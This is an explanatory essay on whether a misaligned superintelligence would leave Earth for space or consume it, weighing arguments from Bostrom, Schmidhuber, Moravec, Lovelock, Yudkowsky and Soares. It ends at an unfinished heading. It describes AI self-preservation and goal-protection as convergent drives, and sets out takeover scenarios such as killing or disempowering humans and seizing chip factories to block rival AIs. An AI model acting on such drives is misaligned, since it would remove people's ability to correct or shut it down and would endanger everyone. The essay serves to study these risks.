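# Would a superintelligent AI leave Earth or reshape it, and can humans foresee how they might go extinct?

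## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including science, engineering and strategy. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and AI researchers have argued for years about what such a system would do if it became more powerful than humanity. Two questions recur in that debate. The first is whether it would move out into space, where nearly all the energy and matter is, or stay and reshape Earth for its own ends. The second is whether, if its activities were going to kill every human, people could work out beforehand how.

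How much there is to foresee depends on what the AI does with Earth. If it leaves and does not touch Earth, there may be no route to extinction, that is, no sequence of causes that ends in the death of every human, and so nothing to foresee. If it stays, its factories and power plants may make the planet unlivable and kill everyone. Such extinction would be incidental, a side effect of activity with another aim, and people can ask which activity would cause it and whether anyone could describe it in time. These cases can overlap, since an AI might kill a great many people while seizing power and then go to space.

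### What the debate takes for granted

Both questions assume that three things happen first. Somebody builds a superintelligence. The system turns out to be misaligned, which means that its goals differ from those its makers intended. Then it, or a group of such systems, gains effectively all power over the future of Earth, which writers on the subject call an AI takeover.

Probabilities in this debate are often conditional in the same way. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a rough guess of around 25 percent for the chance of human extinction if an AI takeover happens. A reader who accepts that guess and thinks takeover has a 10 percent chance of happening should put the chance of extinction by this path at 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5 percent.

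Whether anyone will build a superintelligence is a separate dispute. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's AI system Claude. Within about a day, two organisations that work with the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, cautioned that getting from the announcement to real understanding would take a long time.

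A proof in one field, even this one, is far from outdoing people at nearly everything. Current systems still make basic errors in projects with many steps, and superintelligence remains hypothetical, with no agreed threshold for its arrival, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* noted in the same month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the gap is closing. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported his view that models now lack specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation rather than intelligence. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that self-improving AI will suddenly race ahead. The dispute about Earth concerns what would happen if superintelligence did arrive.

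In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Opposing speakers rarely disputed the present facts. They disagreed mainly because their forecasts and causal claims differed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The sample is one podcast, and language models did the sorting, though two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. If the finding carries over to the narrower dispute about whether a superintelligent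 AI would leave Earth or stay, physics and history can help inform that dispute, which they could not do if the two sides simply valued different things.

### The terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much ability they require. According to Outlook India, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, speaks of AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Google DeepMind has defined it as a system that consistently beats whole teams of specialists in almost all fields, including research that now takes years, according to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență*. DeepMind's stricter definition makes the question about foresight harder, because teams of specialists would be the ones trying to predict what the system might do.

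Misalignment comes in degrees, and ignoring one instruction doesn't by itself make an AI a takeover risk. Redwood Research calls an AI misaligned only if it goes egregiously against its developer's intentions and no other human group controls it. Redwood's definition of takeover excludes power that an AI gets by paying or trading with humans, as long as the AI largely keeps its side of the bargain. Takeover requires a misaligned AI, but people might also lose control of an aligned one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI grants that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", and proposes limits on how far such systems should exceed people.

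An indifferent AI gives human survival no weight, for or against. "Misaligned" and "indifferent" are easy to confuse, and much of the argument concerns the difference. A misaligned AI might have picked up some faint concern for people along with its other goals. It might also have a goal that their deaths would serve, though Redwood Research thinks this unlikely. The difference between zero weight and very slight weight matters because, if saving humans takes few enough of the AI's resources, even slight weight may lead it to save them.

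### Can a very intelligent machine have a pointless goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. This is the best-known form of the orthogonality thesis, the standard answer to many people's first reaction that a mind so capable would know better than to wipe out humanity for the sake of more factories. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis showed intelligence and the other showed goals, a mind's position on one would not fix its position on the other.

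The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible in all the space and time it can reach. More intelligence makes it better at making paperclips but doesn't by itself give it a reason to want something else. Bostrom also imagined an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi forever. He thought goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values.

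The main objection, from moral philosophy, is that there may be moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, and that anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them. David Hume would have rejected the last step because he held that beliefs never motivate without a desire. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but does not depend on it. An agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, could be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs, or could work in such an alien way that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. One may call the man irrational, but he could still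 be superb at planning, the skill that makes an AI powerful.

The reply works, I would say by design, because Bostrom has defined intelligence thinly enough to leave moral insight out of it.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, and it does not establish which are likely. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), a post from the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions* on Bostrom's later book about superintelligence, makes this point by emphasizing that a superintelligence "could be" programmed with stable and overwhelming final goals. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, which also concerns what can exist and what humans could build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that putting a chosen goal into a superintelligence might be hard in practice. Orthogonality therefore defeats the claim that a superintelligence must be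 kind, but it leaves open the weaker claim that an AI trained by people might keep some regard for them.

### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Even a machine with a pointless goal might be harmless if it pursued the goal quietly in a corner. The reason to doubt that it would is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists five such means, and the paperclip maximizer shows how each arises:

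- Survival, because a machine that someone has switched off makes no more paperclips.
- Keeping its goal unchanged, because a machine that someone has reset to make staples will make staples.
- Greater intelligence, which leads to better plans.
- Better technology, which gets more paperclips out of the same steel and energy.
- More resources, which for this machine means matter to turn into paperclips and energy to do it with.

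The list would hardly change if the AI's goal were to calculate pi or count sand grains instead of making paperclips. Bostrom remarks that humans might be a threat to the AI and "certainly constitute physical resources", so it could harm them without hating them.

Bostrom argues that even an AI without rivals could have reason to keep acquiring resources. The obvious objection is that people accumulate wealth far beyond their needs partly for status, mates and influence, whereas an AI without rivals would have no one to impress and might settle for enough computing power to run its own mind. Bostrom answers that, with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal and become very easy to acquire. One successful spacecraft that copies itself could begin settling a large part of the observable universe, so the extra resources would not have to be worth much to justify the launch.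 Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers and defences, and an AI with the goal of making just 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking for ever that it had made 32.

The example of the 32 paperclips applies only to an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value, however small the gain, and that has no more valuable action available. A machine designed to stop once it was sure enough that it had met its goal would not keep going. Bostrom claims only that "many" intelligent agents would pursue the convergent means, and he allows that the presence of other powerful AIs complicates matters in ways nobody yet fully understands. An AI that arrived late might find that its rivals had already taken everything within reach.

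Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to go to space, and Bostrom expects its machinery to spread outwards in a sphere from the planet where it began. Whether the AI would leave Earth alone depends on how much Earth is worth to it and what it would give up by sparing the planet. People on both sides sometimes assume that instrumental convergence settles more of this question than it does. On foresight, Bostrom makes a distinction that both camps could accept. He argues that people can predict that a superintelligence would seek these instrumental means, but not the specific actions it would take to get them, which might even exploit physics that humans have not discovered.

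### Four outcomes that people run together

At least four different things could happen to humans after an AI takeover, though people often treat "the AI takes over" and "everyone dies" as the same claim.

Extinction is the death of every human. Redwood Research adds that an AI takeover must cause the deaths and that they must occur within 300 years of it. It excludes cases where humanity could have continued but made an informed choice not to.

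Mass death kills a large share of people but leaves survivors. An AI might release a pandemic in a failed takeover attempt, or kill most people to make its hold on power safer. One reader who replied to the online post *But why would the AI kill us?* was considering this scale of harm when they put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99. Because mass death is distinct from extinction, Redwood Research can put the chance of extinction at only 25 percent and still expect about half of all living people to die.

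In stranger cases, an AI could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere but keep people captive in a shelter, or it could scan their brains and run their minds as software. Redwood Research counts a copied person as alive if the person agreed to the copying or would agree on reflection, and otherwise counts the copying as a death. Someone who thinks a copy is never the same person would see extinction in some cases where Redwood Research sees none, even if they agreed on every physical event.

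Last, humans might be disempowered, meaning that they live on, perhaps on an Earth much like the present one, but have no say over what happens to it or to anything beyond it. Any takeover that people survive would disempower them, including one by an AI that left for space without killing anyone but kept effective control of the future.

### The positions

Some people expect a superintelligent AI to move into space, which has far more resources than Earth, and to leave humans alone. Others expect an indifferent AI to use Earth as well, because the sunlight that falls on it would still be worth taking, and to kill humans as a side effect. A third group expects the AI to spare humans because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources.

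Some people think humans could not foresee their own extinction, and that they would be to a superintelligence what other animals are to humans. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out this comparison as a formal argument. Others think anything able to kill every human must work through causes that people can list and test.

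## The view that superintelligent machines would move into space and leave Earth to humans

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, is the best-known defender of the view that a superintelligence would go to space and lose interest in Earth. His laboratories developed the long short-term memory network, a neural network that Google, Apple and Amazon later used for speech recognition, translation and voice assistants. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made much of the same case decades earlier, but his forecast for Earth was grimmer.

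### Schmidhuber's argument from resources

Schmidhuber summarised this view in June 2017 at the AI for Good Global Summit, where he said AIs will realise that "most of the resources are not in our thin film of biosphere". According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he expected them to set their own goals and expand where humans cannot follow. In *Falling Walls*, a Scientific American essay written for a Berlin conference that November, he added that space is "hostile to humans but friendly to appropriately designed robots".

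He says the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and geometry supports this. Earth blocks as much sunlight as a flat disc with a radius r of about 6,370 kilometres. At Earth's distance d from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, the light has spread over a sphere of radius d. The disc's area divided by the sphere's is r²/4d², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. About 2.2 billion times as much sunlight misses Earth as hits it, so an AI that wants energy for any purpose has very good reason to look elsewhere.

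Schmidhuber expects AIs to build robot factories in the asteroid belt, the band of rocky bodies between Mars and Jupiter, that will build more factories. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports a 2016 talk in which he predicted trillions of these factories there by 2050. AIs would then fill the galaxy. In his essay he estimates that this would take a few hundred thousand years, and a month later Axios (2017) quoted him as saying "a couple of million years", but his argument doesn't depend on the timetable.

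Plentiful resources explain why AIs would go to space, but not why they would leave people alone. Schmidhuber's explanation for that is curiosity, which he has tried to build into machines since 1990. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he predicts that AIs will at first be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them. They will study both, lose interest once they understand them, and then learn most from one another. He says this would give people "protection through lack of interest on the other side". He made a similar point to the consulting firm BCG, saying that frogs are mostly interested in other frogs and that people don't kill ants just because people are smarter.

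The argument from curiosity is much weaker than the argument from sunlight. AIs that lost interest in humans would have one less possible motive for killing them, the wish to be rid of them, but they might still want the land, light or materials that humans live on. Schmidhuber also says only that this lack of interest would protect humans "at least in the long run". Until then, the AIs would still be studying life, presumably on Earth.

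His essay also describes a huge variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals, and in the podcast he speaks of trillions of types. The essay says that "most" will prefer space but allows that some will remain fascinated with life. If even a few wanted Earth's surface and could take it, humans would still be at risk unless other AIs stopped them. In the interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he called attempts to guarantee that all AIs are friendly "doomed", and argued that physics and the supply of resources would decide which goals spread. If so, an AI that used both the asteroids and Earth would tend to have a slight edge over an otherwise identical AI that used only the asteroids.

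Schmidhuber says in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* that he isn't worried, partly because machines spreading through the Milky Way would be "amazing and wonderful and exciting". That reason doesn't address what would happen to the people who stay on Earth.

### Moravec's machines, which leave and come back

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, argued that machines are better suited to space than people are. People can live there only inside heavy equipment that imitates Earth, whereas small probes were already crossing the solar system unprotected. Apollo put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, while Viking landed machines on Mars for one billion. Because humans cost so much to keep alive in space, he reasoned, any industry there would have more machinery per person than on Earth,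 and the ratio would rise as the machines improved, until people were unnecessary. He called outer space "prime grazing land for machinery" and expected the machines to leave humanity behind.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) added an economic motive. He imagined fully automated companies that still sell to human customers and pay taxes set by human voters. High taxes on large, dangerous plants would push these companies off the planet, and competition would force them into research that is cheaper and safer to do far away. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where it could grow to almost any size using local rock and sunlight. Humans who wanted to turn themselves into superintelligent machines would have to leave too, because the law would forbid it on Earth.

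Moravec's Earth thus stays quiet because machines obey human rules, including taxes, the ban on transformed humans, and "police" clauses in the companies' programming, which might extend to defending the planet. But after an AI takeover, nobody could tax the machines or vote them off Earth, so much of the economic pressure to leave would be gone, although space would still offer physical advantages.

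Moravec also did not expect the arrangement to last. When a parent company on Earth failed, its research division in space would carry on alone and rewrite itself without direction from human voters, and its built-in laws would matter less and less. He called these divisions, together with the ex-humans who had emigrated from Earth, "Exes". They would compete, and the slow ones would be "eaten" and their matter reused. He thought this might be a routine fate for humans who "dally too long on slow Earth".

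He was blunter two years later, when the writer Charles Platt interviewed him for Wired magazine. In Platt's article, *Superhumanism*, Moravec calls an abandoned research division "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and describes a dense sphere of competing machines "expanding outward toward Earth". Platt explains that they would outpace the machines on Earth and be tempted to use the planet, and Moravec then says, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions". He expected the takeover to be swift and painless. It didn't trouble him much, since he regarded the machines as humanity's descendants and thought they might recreate people in simulations. He gave his whole projection a probability of at least 50 percent.

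*Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) gives the clearest reason for machines to come back to Earth. As they spread, they run out of untouched frontier, and success comes to depend on making better use of the matter already within reach. Moravec estimated that 10²⁴ bits could store a city of a million people and that the solar system holds about 10⁵⁶ atoms, enough for 10³⁰ cities at a hundred atoms per bit. Earth has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, about a millionth of the total, and could hold 10²⁴ cities. An early expedition could easily ignore so small a share, but a crowded civilisation might use it once matter became scarce.

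Moravec's work is therefore good support for the claim that machines would go to space. But he disagrees with Schmidhuber about whether people would be safe afterwards.

### How space compares with Earth as a place for machines

Sunlight is the best-supported engineering reason to prefer space. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a panel in space facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, and in a suitable orbit it does so nearly all the time. A square metre of Earth's surface receives an average of roughly 185 watts, because of night, cloud and the angle of the Sun. Collectors in space can also be very large and lightly built, since they don't have to support their own weight or withstand wind.

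The asteroid belt, where Schmidhuber and Moravec both want to put factories, gets almost the same sunlight per square metre as the ground on Earth does on average. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so at 2.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun it falls to about 187 watts per square metre. Machines there could make up for this with very large, thin mirrors, but for energy alone they would do better to move closer to the Sun.

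Rock in the asteroid belt is easy to lift into space. A kilogram needs at least 63 megajoules to escape Earth's gravity but only about 0.13 to escape that of Ceres, the largest asteroid, which is nearly 500 times less. A factory on a small asteroid could practically throw its products into space. Its machines would also have no rain, mud or ice in their joints, and no damp air to rust their metal.

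There is less of this rock than the argument from resources suggests. The whole asteroid belt has about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass, and Earth makes up half the mass of the four rocky planets. Most of the solar system's matter is in the Sun and the giant planets, chiefly as hydrogen and helium. Schmidhuber compares space's resources with those of the biosphere, a thin layer on Earth's surface, and he is plainly right that space has far more. But an AI with a use for a great deal of rock and iron might turn to Earth's interior.

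The first argument against moving to space is the cost of getting there. The 63 megajoules come to only about 17 kilowatt-hours, a few dollars' worth of electricity, but a rocket burns most of its fuel lifting the rest of its fuel, and commercial launches have cost thousands of dollars per kilogram. Getting rid of heat is also harder in space, because a machine there can only radiate it away, while a data centre on Earth can pass it to air or water. An ideal radiator at 27 °C gives off about 460 watts per square metre from each face, so a one-gigawatt computing station would need about 1.1 square kilometres of two-sided panel. That is less than the 3.7 square kilometres of solar panel the station would need at 20 percent efficiency. The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so machines that could run hotter would need much smaller radiators. Industry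 on Earth would also reach a heat limit if it grew large enough.

Repair is probably harder than either. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, a space facility with few or no people nearby would have to build itself, use local resources, make its own replacement parts and manage failures. A signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, so operators on Earth could not steer a facility on Mars through an emergency. Engineers also cannot rehearse every condition beforehand.

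Moravec saw in 1978 that a colony of self-copying factories grows only if it builds new factories faster than the old ones wear out. If each factory produces b copies a year on average and a fraction d of the factories breaks down for good each year, the number grows roughly as e^((b−d)t), where t is time in years. With b = 0.5, the colony doubles about every 21 months if d = 0.1, but dies out if d = 0.6, however much sunlight it has.

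A superintelligence might well solve all of this, but it would have to start on Earth, because the mines, power stations, chip factories and launch sites are here.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun to weigh some of these trade-offs for commercial reasons. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) reports that large technology firms and aerospace startups are drafting plans to move data centres into orbit to meet demand for energy and cooling. It also says that energy is the main operating cost of AI once the equipment is paid for, which explains the appeal of constant sunlight. Cooling is a less obvious reason to move, because equipment in orbit needs radiators to shed its heat.

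Plans to put computers in orbit depend on launches becoming much cheaper. On Earth, one kilowatt of power for five years costs about $3,500 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. If a kilowatt of computing in orbit takes 20 kilograms of panels, radiators and chips, then by a rough calculation the savings on electricity would cover the launch only at prices below about $175 per kilogram, with nothing left for repairs or the panels themselves. If the equipment weighed half as much, the threshold would be $350. Customers have paid thousands of dollars per kilogram.

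For an AI that could make its equipment out of asteroids, the price of a launch from Earth would matter only at the start. The plans for orbital data centres are more informative about the effects on Earth. The companies would still build the chips and satellites here, launch them from here and sell the results to customers here, so expanding into space would add to industry on Earth. A firm that puts a data centre in orbit has no reason to close a profitable one in Texas. These plans are only weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

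### Lovelock's machines that stay

James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis that living things and their surroundings together keep Earth fit for life, expected the machines to stay but still reached a hopeful conclusion. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he argued that electronic beings far quicker than humans would keep the planet cool for their own sake, because overheating would endanger them too. Since plants and other organisms help regulate the temperature, the machines would have a reason to preserve living things. He thought they might regard people much as people regard plants.

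The argument has the merit of not depending on machines being kind, since they would have a selfish reason to look after something that humans also need. It could hold for a period when machines could control the climate only through the living world.

Lovelock's argument gives little reason to expect that machines would spare humans. Forests and plankton may help to keep Earth cool, but humans have been heating it, so machines trying to keep the climate stable might remove humans first. A superintelligence could also cool the planet with mirrors in space or reflective particles in the air instead of relying on the biosphere. Computers shed heat more easily in the cold, so an AI that could choose Earth's temperature might make it too cold for crops to grow. The argument also does not apply to machines that have moved to the asteroids, because their survival would not depend on Earth's climate.

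### Whether space would replace Earth or add to it

Schmidhuber's conclusion depends on machines using space instead of Earth, but his figures show only that they would use space. An AI could take the sunlight that falls on Earth as well as the 2.2 billion times as much that doesn't. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when AIs that don't care about people use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

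The premise has some merit in the early years, when machinery is scarce. A builder then puts each new factory where it will produce most, and if the best sites are all in space, Earth stays as it is. Self-copying factories end that scarcity. Once there are more machines than good sites, builders start using the second-best sites, and Moravec's shrinking frontier reaches Earth.

The premise is also open to doubt for the period before the machines leave. If a self-sufficient seed could weigh a few tonnes, an AI might launch one on existing rockets and hardly disturb anyone. If the seed had to include everything needed to make a modern chip, the AI might first need to build a great deal of industry on Earth. Nobody has built a self-sufficient seed of any size, so estimates of how much Earth would suffer before the departure are guesses. Once the machines could leave, the abundance of space would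 make Earth less important to them, but keeping them off it permanently would require either an enforceable rule or some regard for the people who live there.

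## The view that an indifferent superintelligence would use Earth as well

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI with no concern for human survival would have no reason to leave Earth alone, however much it could get from space. Since the AI could use both Earth and space, they think anyone who expects it to spare Earth has to explain why it would. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, and Soares is its president.

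### The sunlight and the billionaire

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines that the AI builds a Dyson shell, a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. Earth would stay lit only if the AI left a gap in the shell, which would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, the same share that Earth blocks now.

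He then applies the same share to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods group LVMH. Arnault had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and Earth's share of that is $77.18. Arnault wouldn't notice losing that amount, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks. Yudkowsky was answering the "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Some of them say superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

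Readers of the online forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his charitable giving at around $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. A prediction that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another reader said that an earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates as its example and addressed this point: Gates gives away a great deal, but to causes he has chosen rather than to you.

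A related objection is that Arnault turns strangers down partly because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to each of eight billion people would cost over $600 billion, more than three times his fortune, whereas humanity needs only one Earth. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that humans would not be the only ones an AI could be generous to. One imagined a future AI that would have to consider every obsolete AI model before it considered humans.

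Other readers objected that humans would not be asking for a gift, because they already have the sunlight and want to keep it. This is a better objection in Arnault's case, since a man who refuses to give a stranger $77 may still be unwilling to rob one of $77. But the distinction makes no difference to an indifferent AI. Leaving the gap gives it slightly less energy either way, and the fact that people were using the light first matters only to an agent that already gives some weight to people or to what they own.

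Yudkowsky replied that he meant the comparison only to refute the argument from size. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and whether he wants to matters far more than how rich he is. If somebody did manage to make an AI want to keep people alive, Yudkowsky added, it would not even need a large solar system to do so. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

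This successfully answers the argument from size, but it does not show that a superintelligence would be indifferent, which Yudkowsky argues elsewhere. Size still matters because it determines how much the AI would give up by sparing Earth. As the alignment researcher Paul Christiano stressed in his reply to Soares, that loss is so small that a very slight concern for people could outweigh it.

### Soares's other reasons

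In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives several reasons why an indifferent AI would kill people. The first is that Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun or took it apart, even if no machine ever touched the planet. An AI on its way to other stars would still have reason to do this. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun is eight light-minutes away and holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, while the next star is 4.25 light-years away. The move into space that Schmidhuber expects to protect people would also put solar collectors between them and the Sun. However, enclosing or dismantling the Sun would take an enormous amount of construction, so people might live for some time after the takeover before they lost their light.

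Soares's next reason is that the AI could burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalls that the living things on a square metre of ground yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. The AI could collect this energy only once, but even a small gain could help an AI in a hurry. In the *Transcript* of a question session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky says that using up the readily accessible energy on Earth's surface would let an AI start colonising the universe slightly earlier. An earlier start matters to such an AI because the universe is expanding, and more galaxies move permanently out of reach the longer it waits.

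The third reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch for secret projects by people trying to evade it. A commenter on his post disagrees, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with that person's body.

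The AI could also prevent a rival without killing people or guarding them one by one. Training a powerful AI takes advanced chips, which come from a small number of extremely complicated factories, and data centres that are hard to hide. By seizing or destroying these facilities, the AI would stop humans from building a competitor for many years while leaving billions of them alive. Fear of a rival is therefore a good reason for an AI to disempower humans but a weaker reason to kill them all, except perhaps early on, when the AI might not yet be strong enough to control the factories and would be choosing among cruder methods.

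Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe humanity as being "at ground zero" because even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems' worth of resources would have to start on Earth, and the most straightforward way to get them would be to extract Earth's resources until the planet was uninhabitable. This reason depends less than the others on the AI wanting unlimited resources, but it does depend on how much the AI would have to build before it could launch a self-sufficient seed, which nobody can yet estimate well.

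Soares calls the outcome "overdetermined", meaning that any one of his reasons would be enough. But the reasons are less independent than that suggests, because they all fail if the AI is willing to give up a little to keep people alive. Such an AI could leave a gap in the shell, leave the forests standing, guard the chip factories and put its own factories where they would do the least harm.

### What trade does and does not promise

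An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive because it gained by trading with them. People who hope for this often cite the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo worked out in the early nineteenth century. It shows that even a country that is better at making everything can gain from trading with another. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

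| | Time for 10 hot dogs | Time for 15 buns | 30 of each without trade | 30 of each with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia is faster at making both, but it gives up making 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Both countries gain at any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and here the rate is two.

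The example assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist on its own land whether or not anyone trades with it. Yudkowsky objects that a superintelligence could take the land instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot of land feeds one worker, whose labour is worth $20 a day to the AI, and that the same plot would be worth $1,000 a day to the AI if it held solar panels and computers. Trading with her gains the AI at most $20 a day, while taking the land gains it $1,000. Even an AI that never stole could outbid her for the land, because she can't pay $1,000 a day in rent out of earnings of $20.

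*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that Ricardo's law doesn't apply in such cases, rather than that it fails. In Ricardo's model, each side compares trading with being left alone, so each must be free to refuse. The post imagines an evil twin of Ricardo whose model has the dictator of England conquer Portugal and put everybody there to work. The dictator would still want to divide the labour efficiently between the two countries, but a Portuguese worker who refused would die.

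Economists who write about AI make a milder version of the same point. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that both sides gain under the law of comparative advantage, but the law doesn't determine how they divide the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the wage at which employers will hire everyone who wants work may be too low to live on.

Horses are the usual example given for the claim that trade won't protect a party whose upkeep costs more than its work is worth. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, as cars, trucks and tractors took over their work. Horses could still do some jobs, but fewer and fewer of those jobs paid for the hay and the pasture, so owners bred fewer animals and sent many of the old ones to slaughter. This record supports the claim, but horses did not go extinct. Soares notes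 that they survived because some people like having them around, and an indifferent AI would have no such liking for humans.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, takes up this comparison because many readers had raised it against his earlier argument that AI will not make human labour worthless. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that people can specialise and trade with AIs because the two are far from perfect substitutes, and that people who own AIs will spend their gains on things other people can produce. It grants that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anybody enough to eat. The argument about owners may well be right for an economy that humans still run, but after an AI takeover the AIs would no longer have human owners with money to spend.

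It is more doubtful that people could sell anything to the AIs themselves. One of Yudkowsky's critics on LessWrong observed that workers regularly earn far more than $77 from billionaires without any charity. Billionaires pay them because they have no cheaper way to get the work done, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have more efficient alternatives to human workers. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they point to chess, where a human and a program playing together do better than a human alone but worse than the program alone. Chess is a narrow case, but a superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly every mental task, and it could presumably build machines for the physical ones. Human labour would be worth most to it before it had its own robots.

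### Why one unsatisfied goal is enough

The sunlight argument depends on the AI wanting all the light it can get. An AI might instead want only a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some preferences are satiable, meaning that they have a limit. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but people on land don't hoard oxygen. However, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent with many preferences is satiable only if all of its preferences are.

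Suppose an AI has a hundred goals. It can fully meet each of the first 99 with one gigawatt of power, and each is worth one point when met. The last goal has no limit but is worth only a thousandth of a point per gigawatt. The AI uses its first 99 gigawatts on the limited goals, because they yield a thousand times more points per gigawatt. It then uses every further gigawatt, up to the whole output of the Sun, on the last goal despite its low value, because more power would add nothing to the other 99.

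Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely at least one of them is to be open-ended. If each of a hundred goals had an independent 5 percent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. Even an AI with a single simple goal might keep finding uses for more resources. If it wanted only to paint one car red, it could spend extra energy on making sure the car was red and on defences in case someone tried to paint it blue, much as Bostrom's machine keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

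The same reasoning could also favour human survival. If one of the 99 limited goals happened to be that humans stay alive, the AI would devote resources to that before it put any into the open-ended goal. A mind with many messy goals is more likely to want everything, but it is also more likely to want something that involves people. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would turn out well for the people, because an AI that wanted humans around might not want them free or happy.

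Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers make use of satiable goals by giving AIs the things they want that are easy to provide, so that the AIs don't need to act subversively to get them. The paper notes a drawback that is consistent with the arithmetic above. If an AI also wants to disempower its developers, satisfying its easily met wants leaves it free to concentrate on disempowering them.

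### AIs that might stop early

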